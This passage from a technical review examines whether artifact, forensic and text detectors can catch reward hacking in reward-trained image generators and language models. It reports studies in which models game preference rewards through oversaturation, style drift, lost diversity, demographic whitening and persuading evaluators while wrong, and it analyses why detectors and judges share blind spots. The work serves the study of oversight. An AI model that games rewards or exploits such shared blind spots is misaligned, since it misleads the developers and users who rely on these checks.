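The HPS run might have shown more later on, but Hong and colleagues plotted only the steps before its metrics began to collapse, soon after step 1,200. Once the metrics were collapsing, however, a developer would hardly have needed a detector to notice a problem.

### Realism in the small and the large model

The clearest sign of harm comes from Hong and colleagues' tests of the finished models on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates images for realism, aesthetics and consistency with the prompt.

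| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.570 | 0.676 |

In the 7B model, HPS training raised the aesthetic rating by 0.10 but lowered realism by 0.07 and consistency with the prompt from 0.434 to 0.416. If realism is one of the developer's goals, this is close to a textbook case of reward gaming. In the 1B model, however, the same reward raised realism by about 0.10. LMM4LMM, a second benchmark with different judges, showed the same pattern with smaller changes. Its perception score, which covers clarity, authenticity and aesthetics, rose from 0.406 to 0.424 in the 1B model and fell from 0.439 to 0.436 in the 7B model.

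After HPS training, the two models ended at similar levels of realism, 0.45 and 0.47. HPS may pull a generator towards a particular look that is more realistic than a weak model's ordinary output but less realistic than a strong model's. Two models are too few to establish this. If it is right, though, a reward can help an early, weak generator and damage a later, better one, and tests of a detector on weak generators alone might never include the harmful case.

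Hong and colleagues also report EvalAlign, a score that is close to a second flaw detector. It uses a vision-language model to rate faithfulness, meaning how accurately the picture's content matches reality. HPS training moved the score from 0.869 to 0.854 in the 7B model and from 0.764 to 0.757 in the 1B model. No reward shifted it by more than 0.03 in either direction, although larger changes were possible, since adding ArtifactReward to HPS training raised the 7B model's score to 1.07. After HPS training, GPT-4o's ratings showed a clear loss of realism in the 7B model and a gain in the 1B model, but EvalAlign, which should reflect visible flaws, fell only slightly in both.

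One reason may be that HPS damages realism mainly through colour. Oversaturation affects the whole image, and an instruction to disregard artistic style might let some of it pass.

### A forensic detector on FLUX.1-dev

The experiments on Janus-Pro used no forensic detector. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used one in a small comparison in *RealGen*, a project that trains generators to evade detectors. To show what preference rewards do to photorealism, they trained FLUX.1-dev on PickScore and, separately, on HPSv2.1. They then scored the results with Effort, a forensic detector that neither run had trained against.

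GPT-5 judged the same models in two ways. It estimated how likely a single image was to be real, and it chose the more realistic image from a pair made up of a generated image and a real photograph of a similar scene. The prompts came from captions of 1,000 photographs, a large share of which were portraits. All figures are percentages, and higher means more realistic.

| Model | Effort's "real" score | GPT-5's "real" score | Wins against real photographs |
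|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 14.85 | 43.03 | 12.61 |
| Trained on PickScore | 12.75 | 45.15 | 22.96 |
| Trained on HPSv2.1 | 11.46 | 39.00 | 19.12 |

According to Effort, both rewards made the images more machine-like. The paired comparisons showed the opposite change, with GPT-5 choosing the images over real photographs as more real much more often than before. GPT-5's ratings of the HPSv2.1 images were also inconsistent, since it rated them less real one at a time but more real in pairs.

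This has several possible explanations. Effort may have responded to damage that GPT-5 missed. Ye and colleagues inspected the images and found that both rewards pushed them towards cartoonish or artistic styles and left skin looking oily, which supports this explanation. Alternatively, the images may have become more convincing while a trace invisible to viewers grew stronger. GPT-5 may also have picked the more attractive picture when asked for the more realistic one. Finally, the drops in Effort's score may be noise, since they were only 2.1 and 3.4 points and there is no margin of error to compare them against.

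Effort's scores for other generators don't help us choose among these. It gave GPT-Image-1 a "real" score of 5.70, the lowest in the study, although that model won 33.71% of its comparisons with photographs, far more than FLUX.1-dev. A low score from Effort therefore doesn't reliably mean that an image looks fake.

Reward training leaves the decoder unchanged, so the drop must come from a change in the diffusion model's output, whether in content, style or fainter traces. Finding out whether the drop reflects gaming would require showing people the images from before and after training. If they preferred the earlier images, Effort detected gaming that GPT-5's paired judgments missed, whereas a preference for the later ones would make the drop a false alarm.

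### Drift in colour and style

Other studies describe gaming that is obvious across a run but hard to define as a flaw in any one image. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), the HPSv2 reward kept rising while the images became severely oversaturated from about step 160. Training on UnifiedReward instead made the images unnaturally dark. Ye and colleagues mention that HPSv2 favours reddish images and PickScore purple ones. Sunset photographs are red and night photographs are dark, so neither property proves that a given image is defective. A developer can measure the drift directly as a change in the average, or detect it with a discriminator trained on outputs from before and after the change.

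*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* builds this distinction into its detectors. The paper examines 205 failures of a reward-trained FLUX.2 [dev] and identifies two recurring kinds. The first is unrequested garbled text, such as strings of letters on a napkin, which a vision-language model can find in a single image. The second is a drift towards photorealism in pictures meant to look like illustrations. For example, when a prompt asked for the storybook style of the illustrator Elsa Beskow, the trained model produced a more photographic image.

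To detect the drift, the team had a vision-language model compare each of the trained model's pictures with one that the untrained model made from the same prompt. They argue that it is hard to tell from the trained model's picture alone how much photorealism is too much. The vision-language model judged each pair twice, once in each order, because such judges can favour a picture for its position.

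A forensic detector could easily score this case in the wrong direction, because an output that looks more like a photograph may well score as more real, even though the user asked for a drawing. Ye and colleagues saw the opposite drift in FLUX.1-dev, from photographs towards cartoons. The direction depends on the reward and the starting model, so a developer should look at the images after an unexpected shift either way.

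### Preference training and text detectors

Text detectors mostly rely on how predictable the words are. Basani and Chen (2025), in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, use the surprisal of each token, a word or piece of a word:

$$S(x_t) = -\log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

A token to which a language model gave a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6. In a comparison of 200 human essays with 200 by GPT-4-Turbo, the generated essays had lower average surprisal and varied less. Preference training could strengthen this pattern if it teaches a model to favour a small set of well-rated phrasings.

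Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's text easier to detect. They compared three stages of Llama-7B: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and the model after PPO training on a preference reward with a KL penalty. The tasks were answering Stack Exchange questions, where many answers contain code, and following general instructions. The detectors were Fast-DetectGPT, which uses a language model's token probabilities and needs no training on labelled texts, and GPTZero, a trained commercial detector. Each test used 100 generated and 100 human texts. The table gives the AUROC.

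| Task and detector | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Instructions, GPTZero | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Questions, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Questions, GPTZero | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Both detectors improved on instructions at every training stage, and about half of the gain came from ordinary fine-tuning, before any reward was involved. On questions, preference training made the text harder to detect than it was after fine-tuning. With 100 texts in each class, an AUROC of 0.84 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the declines on questions are close to the smallest change this sample can detect, while the gains on instructions are well above it.

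Length probably explains much of the gain, since both detectors worked better on long answers. When asked what soil suits a cactus, the base model replied in six words, while the preference-trained model wrote a paragraph that also covered watering and sunlight. Xu and Zubiaga also found more repetition, with the share of distinct word sequences falling from 0.42 to 0.24 after fine-tuning and to 0.18 after preference training. But that measure tends to fall as texts get longer, even if the writing is no more monotonous. The human texts for the instruction task came from a biomedical dataset, so differences in subject may also have affected the scores.

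None of this shows that the detectors responded to gaming. On instructions, an AI judge preferred the preference-trained model's answers to those of a GPT-4 model 20.6% of the time, up from 9.4% after fine-tuning and 1.1% for the base model. On questions, the overlap with reference answers fell slightly, with one common measure at 0.194 for the base model, 0.193 after fine-tuning and 0.179 after preference training. Detectability therefore moved in the same direction as measured quality, whereas a check on gaming needs it to rise as quality falls. The judge may have been too generous to long answers, in which case the padding was a form of gaming and the detectors picked up its side effect. Xu and Zubiaga's figures aren't enough to tell which reading is right.

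The second premise therefore has only partial support for visible flaws and for text. Reward training changes outputs in ways that some detectors register, but the size and even the direction of the change vary, and no experiment covered here links the change to a loss of quality that people confirmed.

### Gaming that leaves no mark on a single output

A generator can also raise its reward without leaving artifacts in any individual output. Better flaw or forensic detectors would not solve this, because the fault lies in the set of outputs as a whole, in factual errors, or in a mismatch between an output and the request.

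*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium lost diversity when trained on PickScore or HPSv2, and that a KL penalty only partly prevented it. Its measures include the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different images a set contains. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) measures diversity as the average visual distance between pairs of images. Both measures require a set of images, so single-image detectors miss the loss.

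A discriminator trained on outputs from before and after reward training could detect a loss of variety. Suppose the original model answers a prompt with ten kinds of picture, equally often, and the trained model produces only one of them. That kind makes up a tenth of the old outputs and all of the new ones. Given equal numbers of old and new images, an ideal discriminator would assign such a picture a probability of $0.1/(0.1+1)$, or 9%, of coming from the original model, compared with 50% if nothing had changed. In practice, the discriminator needs many images for each prompt. With one image for each of several thousand prompts, it could learn the difference only if the surviving pictures shared some feature across prompts.

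**Demographic shifts.** Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, studied what happens to the people in a picture when a reward rises. They left the generators unchanged and instead adjusted the random noise $\varepsilon$ from which each image starts, searching for

$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_{\varepsilon}\, R\bigl(G(\varepsilon,p),\,p\bigr),$$

where $G$ is the generator, $R$ the reward and $p$ the prompt. The prompts did not specify race or gender, as in "a photo of a doctor". For each one, the researchers first found noise that produced a person of a chosen race and gender. They then raised the reward and classified the person again by comparing the image with portraits of people who had stated their own race.

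Optimising HPS turned 89.2% of Asian, Black and Latino subjects into people the classifier labelled White, averaged over the three groups, and optimising ImageReward did so for 76.1%. Almost all the subjects who started as White were still labelled White. As a control, Abdel Magid and colleagues maximised fine detail in the image, which involves no learned preferences. The same average, calculated from their control results, is about 20%, and PickScore's is only slightly higher at 21%.

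The classifier relies on CLIP, the network from which HPS was developed, so optimising HPS might mislead the classifier without changing the person. But PickScore also comes from CLIP and had little effect, while ImageReward comes from a different network and had a large one. A more serious limitation is that the experiment didn't involve training a generator. It shows which way the rewards push, but not whether training a generator on them would have as large an effect.

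PickScore has a different bias, which raised the rate of sexualised images by 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male ones. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that models trained on human preferences also tend to favour attractive faces, though ImageReward does so less than others. A generator could exploit that preference by making everyone better-looking, without introducing any flaw.

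A flaw detector would pass all of these pictures. A forensic detector might give a different score after the shift, since an image's content can affect its features, but nobody could tell from the score what had changed. Counting the outputs with a classifier for the relevant attribute works better, provided the developer has thought of that attribute. A discriminator can be used without specifying attributes in advance, but it needs a suitable reference. If most of the doctors in the reference photographs are White, a generator that stops drawing other doctors moves closer to the reference. Using the untrained generator's outputs from the same prompts as the reference avoids that particular problem.

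Xu and Zubiaga, citing a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and others, warn that preference training can teach a language model to persuade its human evaluators even when it is wrong. Artifact detectors can do little to catch such errors. If a fluent answer dates an event to 1913 instead of 1912, one token is different and the surprisal of the passage barely changes. A discriminator would do no better unless false answers also differed in style. Someone has to check the claim against a source, which is a different task from deciding whether a machine wrote it.

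Reward gaming can produce flawless images that don't match the prompt. Abdel Magid and colleagues mention earlier work in which optimising the noise produced high-scoring images of this kind. The aesthetic score is especially vulnerable because it doesn't take the prompt as input, so a beautiful landscape scores well whatever the user asked for. Nearly all flaw and forensic detectors have the same limitation. A discriminator could detect the mismatch if it received each image with its prompt and learned from correctly matched pairs.

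Developers more often use a vision-language model that answers questions about what the prompt requires. The team that trained FLUX.2 [dev] prepared about 182,000 such questions for 10,000 prompts. A model can also learn to game these questions. One prompt was for an image in which children's toys appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A model trained on preference and on such questions also put a solid wooden horse on the table, probably because a solid toy is easier to recognise than one made of steam.

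## When detectors and reward models make the same mistakes

A detector that responds to reward gaming can still be a poor check if it is wrong about the same outputs as the reward model. Suppose a reward model overrates images of chairs with melted legs. If the detector also misses melted legs, it doesn't help with the images where the developer needs it. Training makes the problem worse because it moves the generator towards whatever the reward model overrates. The third premise is that the two models' errors don't coincide in this way.

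### Independent errors and correlated scores

Write the score that evaluator $j$ gives to output $x$ as

$$s_j(x) = q(x) + e_j(x),$$

where $q$ is the true quality and $e_j$ the evaluator's error. For a detector, take the score for looking clean or real, put on the same scale as the reward. Two evaluators have independent errors if, among outputs of the same true quality, one evaluator's error gives no information about the other's. Studies usually measure a weaker condition, which is that the errors are uncorrelated.

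A low correlation between scores is something else. If errors are unrelated to quality, and both evaluators have error variance $\sigma^2$ and error correlation $\rho$, then

$$\text{Corr}(s_1,s_2) = \frac{\text{Var}(q)+\rho\sigma^2}{\text{Var}(q)+\sigma^2}.$$

Two accurate evaluators with $\text{Var}(q)=1$, $\sigma^2=0.25$ and no shared error have scores that correlate at 0.80, because both follow quality. If two poor evaluators score outputs of similar quality, with $\text{Var}(q)=0.1$, $\sigma^2=1$ and $\rho=0.5$, their scores correlate at only 0.55, although they share much of their error. A detector that produced random numbers would have zero correlation with every reward model but would be useless.

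A detector's value as a check depends on how often it is right when the reward model is wrong. Suppose each is wrong on 30% of outputs. If their errors are independent, the detector is right on 70% of the outputs the reward model gets wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.391, the detector's overall accuracy is unchanged, but both are wrong on $0.3^2 + 0.391\times0.3\times0.7 = 17.2\%$ of outputs, so the detector is right on only 43% of the outputs the reward model gets wrong.

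### Nine judges that count as two

The correlation of 0.391 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who measured how much a panel of language models gains from its size. If $k$ evaluators have equal error variance $\sigma^2$ and average error correlation $\rho$, the error of their average score has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\bigl(1+(k-1)\rho\bigr).$$

Independent evaluators would reach the same variance with a panel of only

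$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

members, which is the effective number of evaluators. It equals $k$ when errors are uncorrelated and 1 when they are identical.

Kohli's panel had nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled every pair, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct. The average error correlation $\rho$ over the 36 pairs of judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to $9/(1+8\times0.391) = 2.18$ independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind would barely help, since the effective number cannot exceed $1/\rho$, or about 2.6.

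All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. In simulations with independent judges, the majority was right about 94% of the time.

The judges could err on the same items simply because those items are harder. To test this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation fell to 0.060, so this kind of difficulty explains little of the original correlation. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. On RewardBench, where the task is to choose the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.440.

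These judges all answered the same question, whereas a reward model and an artifact detector have different tasks. Their errors may well overlap less, so we can't use Kohli's figure to estimate that overlap. But the figure does show that models from different developers can share far more error than their variety suggests. A detector and a reward model with a correlation of 0.391 would be equivalent to 1.44 independent evaluators.

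### What disagreement can reveal

A developer might hope to find bad outputs by looking for those on which the evaluators disagree. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show what this can and can't detect. Split each evaluator's error into a part $c$ that all evaluators share and a part $u_j$ of its own, with all parts independent. Let the disagreement $D$ be the average squared distance of the $k$ scores from their mean. Then

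$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{k}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{k-1}{k}\,\text{Var}(u).$$

The shared error $c$ moves all the scores together, so it distorts their average but has no effect on disagreement. If an image's true quality is 5, three evaluators that score it 8, 5 and 2 disagree widely but have the correct average, while three that all score it 8 agree perfectly and overrate it by 3 points.

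No statistic computed from the scores alone can distinguish a good output from one that every evaluator overrates. If we add any amount $h(x)$ to the true quality of each output $x$ and subtract it from every evaluator's error, all the scores stay the same. The developer therefore needs an outside measure of quality, such as human ratings.

Ratings have errors too, which can make evaluators' errors look more correlated than they are. If a rating equals the true quality plus noise of variance $\tau^2$, the same noise enters the estimated error of every evaluator. If a detector and a reward model have unrelated errors, each of variance 1, and $\tau^2 = 0.5$, their errors will appear to correlate at $0.5/1.5 = 0.33$. Afrin and Shihab propose using two sets of ratings with independent noise and measuring the detector's error against one set and the reward model's error against the other.

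Errors that evaluators share do more harm when the developer generates many outputs and keeps the one with the highest average score across evaluators. If the error of that average has variance $v$ and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the output chosen from $K$ candidates is overrated by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ in expectation, apart from a constant offset for the prompt. For four evaluators with error variance 1 and $K=32$, this limit is 1.3 if their errors are uncorrelated and 2.1 if they correlate at 0.5.

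Afrin and Shihab also tested five learned judges on a small language model's answers to 120 mathematics problems. Averaging all five judges' scores instead of using one judge raised the share of correct answers selected by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. It also reduced how far the judges overrated the selected answers. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average. It is hard to generalise from these gains because the model solved only about 3% of the problems it attempted.

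Another of their results poses a problem for measuring errors in image scoring. They compared two judges from different model families as outside measures of quality, and the two correlated at 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Most image prompts, like open-ended ones, have no answer that can be checked, so evaluators may disagree about what quality is. If they do, the size of an error depends on whose ratings are treated as correct.

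### Reward models that fail together

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied the errors that reward models share while language models are being optimised. They trained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

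The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. On pairs of summaries, those of the largest size averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models' scores differed much more on outputs that one of them had picked as the best of many. Models built on the same pretrained copy as that model also scored its pick highly, while those built on other copies scored it clearly lower. Fine-tuning the same copy again mostly reproduced the same errors.

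Ensembles therefore worked better when their members came from different copies. Eisenstein and colleagues selected summaries using either a single reward model or the average of five, then had a larger reward model compare the selections with the generator's ordinary output. The selected summary won 90% of the time with five different copies, 87.3% with one copy fine-tuned five times, and 85.3% with a single reward model.

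Even the more varied ensembles failed when all their members rewarded the same flaws. A generator trained to be helpful began writing about half its answers as lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Training on summary quality doubled the length of summaries. Training on factual consistency made them shorter and removed numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

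Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves outputs far from the reward models' training data, where the models all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) similarly prove that as an ensemble of reward models grows, training on it approaches the result of training on the true reward if the models' errors are unbiased, but reward gaming persists if they share errors.

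The larger reward model used as the judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. When Eisenstein and colleagues replaced it with PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those data, they found more cases in which further training made the outputs worse. This result is the best argument for using an artifact detector instead of another preference model. The detector is trained on labels for where an image came from or whether it has flaws, so it has no direct way to learn the annotators' taste for lists or bright colours. It may still have acquired similar errors from its pretraining.

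### A paired test of flaws

The most direct evidence on image evaluators comes from 202 human-labeled pairs of clean and flawed images that Hong and colleagues assembled. A scorer gets one point for rating the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
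| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |

Guessing would give 0.50 with a standard error of about 0.035, so HPS and DeQA did no better than chance. The aesthetic score and MANIQA, an image-quality model, did significantly worse than chance, scoring the flawed image higher in about three pairs out of five. This is perhaps because they favour detailed, colourful pictures, which are more likely to contain mistakes. A generator trained on either score could raise its reward by making flawed images more often.

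Grounding DINO and ORM fail in a different way, by giving both images the same score, which they did in more than 70% of pairs. When their scores differed, they usually favored the right image. Under GRPO, a tie pushes the generator neither toward the flaw nor away from it. UnifiedReward also tied often, on 92 pairs, and was right on 86 of the other 110.

ArtifactReward was the most accurate scorer, but the third premise depends on which pairs it got wrong. Hong and colleagues report totals for each scorer but not how often two scorers failed on the same pair. HPS was wrong on 94 pairs and ArtifactReward on 39. If the errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about 18 pairs. The totals allow any overlap from 0 to 39 pairs, which corresponds to an error correlation between −0.46 and 0.52.

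Even so, the totals show that ArtifactReward corrects more than half of HPS's mistakes on these images, however the two models' errors overlap. If all 39 of ArtifactReward's errors and both its ties fell among the 94 pairs that HPS got wrong, ArtifactReward would still have scored the clean image higher in 53 of them, or 56%. If the errors were independent, the figure would be about 80%. For ImageReward, the same calculation guarantees corrections for only 21 of 62 mistakes, because ImageReward makes fewer mistakes than HPS.

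Hong and colleagues report individual scores for four image pairs. In all four, HPS scored the flawed image higher and ArtifactReward scored the clean one higher. For the prompt "a photo of a bird above a scissors", HPS gave the clean image 0.280 and the flawed one 0.299, while ArtifactReward gave them 0.84 and 0.48. The researchers selected these pairs as illustrations, so the scores show that the errors can differ but not how often.

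The 80% accuracy may also be too high. Hong and colleagues don't describe a separate test set or say whether the 202 pairs include images they used to tune ArtifactReward's instruction. If they do, the accuracy partly reflects choosing the instruction that worked best on the test images. The effect may be small, since they tuned only the instruction. The minimum of 56% has the same weakness, because it depends on the count of only 39 errors.

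The pairs are also a fixed collection, so they can't show what happens as a generator trains. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models disagreed more as training went on but still shared certain errors. A flaw detector might likewise correct many of a reward model's ordinary mistakes but miss the ones a generator learns to exploit.

### A reward model used as a detector

In text, detectors and reward models are less clearly separate. Lee, Tack and Shin (2024), in *ReMoDetect*, found that an unmodified reward model can detect machine-written text. They used an open model with about 0.4 billion parameters, trained on people's choices between two answers, and treated a high reward as a sign that a machine had written the text. On stories by GPT-4 and by people, this gave an AUROC of 0.928, compared with 0.961 for Fast-DetectGPT.

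Their explanation is that developers train chatbots so heavily to produce text people prefer that reward models score it above human writing. A reward model can then recognise text from chatbots trained with other reward models, because all these reward models reflect similar preferences.

The figure of 0.928 applies only to stories. Averaged over stories, news articles and answers to biomedical questions, the unmodified reward model had an AUROC of 0.79 on GPT-4's text, which implies an average of about 0.72 for the other two types. At a threshold that flagged 1% of human texts, it flagged 16.7% of GPT-4's. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned it to score ChatGPT's answers above human ones, with partly rewritten human answers in between. The average AUROC rose to 0.979, but fine-tuning had turned the reward model into an ordinary trained detector.

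Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, derived a reward from two versions of a language model instead. The formula for the ideal generator under a KL penalty can be solved for the reward, which gives

$$r(x) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)} + \beta\log Z.$$

Anyone with the instruction-tuned and base versions of a model can compute an implicit reward for a text by comparing the probabilities the two versions give it. Liu and colleagues did this with 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models and classified texts with a high implicit reward as machine-written. The AUROC was between 0.97 and 0.98 on three main tasks of the DetectRL benchmark, which vary the subject, the generator and the attempts at disguise.

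The same experiments show that the link is far from general. The reward model that Lee and colleagues started from scored only 0.70 to 0.73 on these tasks. Two newer reward models, built on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, scored between 0.45 and 0.51, no better than guessing. Results for the implicit reward depended heavily on the model family. Its average over all tasks, which mixes AUROC with another accuracy measure, was 91.8% with Llama 3.2 and 69.7% with one of the Qwen2.5 models.

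An implicit reward also reflects everything that changed between the base model and the tuned one, including both human preferences and what the model learned by imitating example answers. A high ratio may therefore mean only that the text resembles the output of tuned chatbots. The method gives strong evidence that tuning leaves a recognisable mark, but weaker evidence that preference rewards in particular cause it.

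### One signal with two signs

Where the link holds, the same number counts in favour of a text as a reward and against it as a detector score. Both readings can be correct, because a chatbot's answer can be both good and machine-made. It is a mistake for a developer to treat evidence of machine origin as evidence of gaming.

In the extreme case, the detector's machine-likeness score is the reward $r$ itself. Every successful training run would then raise the detector's score and set off the alarm, whether the outputs improved or the generator gamed the reward. Subtracting the detector's score from the reward with weight $\lambda$ would not help, because the generator would train on $r-\lambda r = (1-\lambda)r$. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so any $\lambda$ below 1 would leave training essentially unchanged. Setting $\lambda=1$ would make every reward zero, and a larger $\lambda$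 would train the generator to minimize $r$.

A real detector overlaps only partly with the reward, but the formula for the implicit reward shows that some overlap is hard to avoid. Consider a discriminator that separates a generator's outputs after reward training from its outputs before. In the ideal case its log-odds are the log of the density ratio, which here is

$$\log\frac{p^*(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)} = \frac{r(x)}{\beta} - \log Z.$$

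For any one prompt, this discriminator ranks outputs exactly as the reward model does. It can show that training changed the generator, and in which direction, but it provides no independent information about quality. If real images are used as the reference, the discriminator's score also includes a term for how the generator differed from real data before training, but it still contains the reward term.

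The identity holds only when the generator has reached the optimum and the discriminator is ideal. It doesn't hold for a flaw detector, by design, because the detector's labels don't depend on how often a generator produces an image.

Liu and colleagues give an example of how quality and origin become confused. When a language model polished human-written texts, the implicit reward became worse at separating them from fully generated ones. Its AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.94 or higher when the human texts had been paraphrased or translated back and forth. They attribute this to polishing improving the writing, which raises its reward.

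### Rankings of 13 image generators

For images, one can look for a similar link in the results of Ye and colleagues, who scored their own generator and 13 competing ones with several detectors and preference models. The Spearman correlation compares two rankings of the 13 competitors. If $d_i$ is the difference between generator $i$'s two ranks,

$$r_s = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

For the detector Effort and the preference model HPSv2.1, the squared differences sum to 472, so $r_s = 1-2832/2184 = -0.30$. For Effort and Forensic-Chat, a detector that judges visible content, they sum to 310, so $r_s = 0.15$. The table adds two pairs, including one with OmniAID, a detector of less visible traces. A higher detector score means the images look more real. The 95% ranges are approximate.

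| Pair | Spearman correlation | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Effort and HPSv2.1 | −0.30 | −0.73 to 0.30 |
| Forensic-Chat and HPSv2.1 | −0.08 | −0.61 to 0.49 |
| Effort and Forensic-Chat | 0.15 | −0.44 to 0.65 |
| Forensic-Chat and OmniAID | 0.77 | 0.38 to 0.93 |

Only the last correlation is significant at the 5% level, which with 13 generators requires a value beyond about ±0.55. The correlation of −0.30 has the sign we would expect from the text results, since Effort rates the output of generators with higher preference scores as slightly more machine-made. But the data are consistent with anything from a strong negative relation to a weak positive one.

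A single generator can also change the correlations substantially. GPT-Image-1 ranks highest of the 13 generators on Forensic-Chat and lowest on Effort. Without it, the correlation between the two detectors rises from 0.15 to 0.46, and the correlation between Effort and HPSv2.1 weakens from −0.30 to −0.17. The 13 generators are also not independent samples, because five belong to the FLUX family.

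The larger problem is that these are correlations of scores, and the third premise concerns errors. One possible correction is to control for quality, using each generator's win rate against real photographs, as decided by AI judges, as a proxy. Holding that win rate constant leaves the correlation between Effort and HPSv2.1 at −0.30 and lowers the one between the two detectors from 0.15 to −0.03. But this still compares averages across generators, so two evaluators could rank all 13 generators differently and yet miss the same defects, such as melted chair legs, in every generator's pictures.

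### Shared backbones

Many detectors and reward models start from the same pretrained network. HPS, PickScore and the forensic detector UnivFD are all built on CLIP, and the aesthetic score is a small network that runs on CLIP's features. Forensic-Chat and ArtifactReward are both built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Hong and colleagues mention AR-GRPO, a training method that uses a smaller Qwen2.5-VL model to reward realism. Anyone who checked its results with ArtifactReward would be checking one Qwen2.5-VL model with another.

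A shared backbone can cause shared errors. If the network gives almost the same features to a hand with five fingers and a hand with six, no classifier that uses only those features can separate them, whether it predicts preferences or detects flaws. Fine-tuning the backbone can restore some of the difference, but the results of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that much of the original error survives. Their reward models differed only in random seed, and those that shared a pretrained copy still made more similar mistakes than those that did not.

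Building a detector on a different backbone from the reward model is sensible, but it may not achieve much by itself. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different developers. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Large models learn from overlapping data by similar methods, which may matter more than the choice of backbone. Eisenstein and colleagues' T5 models benefited from separate pretraining, but their training text and preference labels still came from common sources.

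For images, the paired test gives only weak evidence that a reward model's backbone affects its accuracy. HPS and the aesthetic score, which both use CLIP, had accuracies of 0.53 and 0.42, while ImageReward, which uses BLIP, reached 0.68. The three models also differ in their training data and in what they predict, so the gap can't be attributed to the backbone alone.

A direct test of the third premise would have two separate groups of people rate outputs from several stages of a reward-training run. It would then compare how often the detector flags outputs that the reward model overrates with how often it flags equally good outputs that the reward model scores correctly. None of the studies above did this. Hong and colleagues' pairs come closest, and a table of both scorers' results on each of the 202 pairs would narrow the range of −0.46 to 0.52 to a single number.

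## Training a generator against a fixed detector

The fourth premise is that a detector remains a useful check once developers use its score to train the generator. The simplest case is a frozen detector, which stays the same during training. Both its correct judgments and its mistakes then shape what the generator learns. This happens even if the detector shares no errors with the reward model, because training favours whatever raises the combined score.

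### How a detector becomes a proxy

Let $s(x)$ be the score that training raises, such as a preference reward plus the detector's score for looking clean or real, and let $q(x)$ be the true quality. The ideal generator under a KL penalty produces image $x$ with a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{\eta s(x)}$, where $\eta = 1/\beta$ measures how hard training pushes. Differentiating the average score and the average quality with respect to $\eta$ gives

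$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\mathbb{E}[s] = \text{Var}(s), \qquad \frac{d}{d\eta}\mathbb{E}[q] = \text{Cov}(q,s).$$

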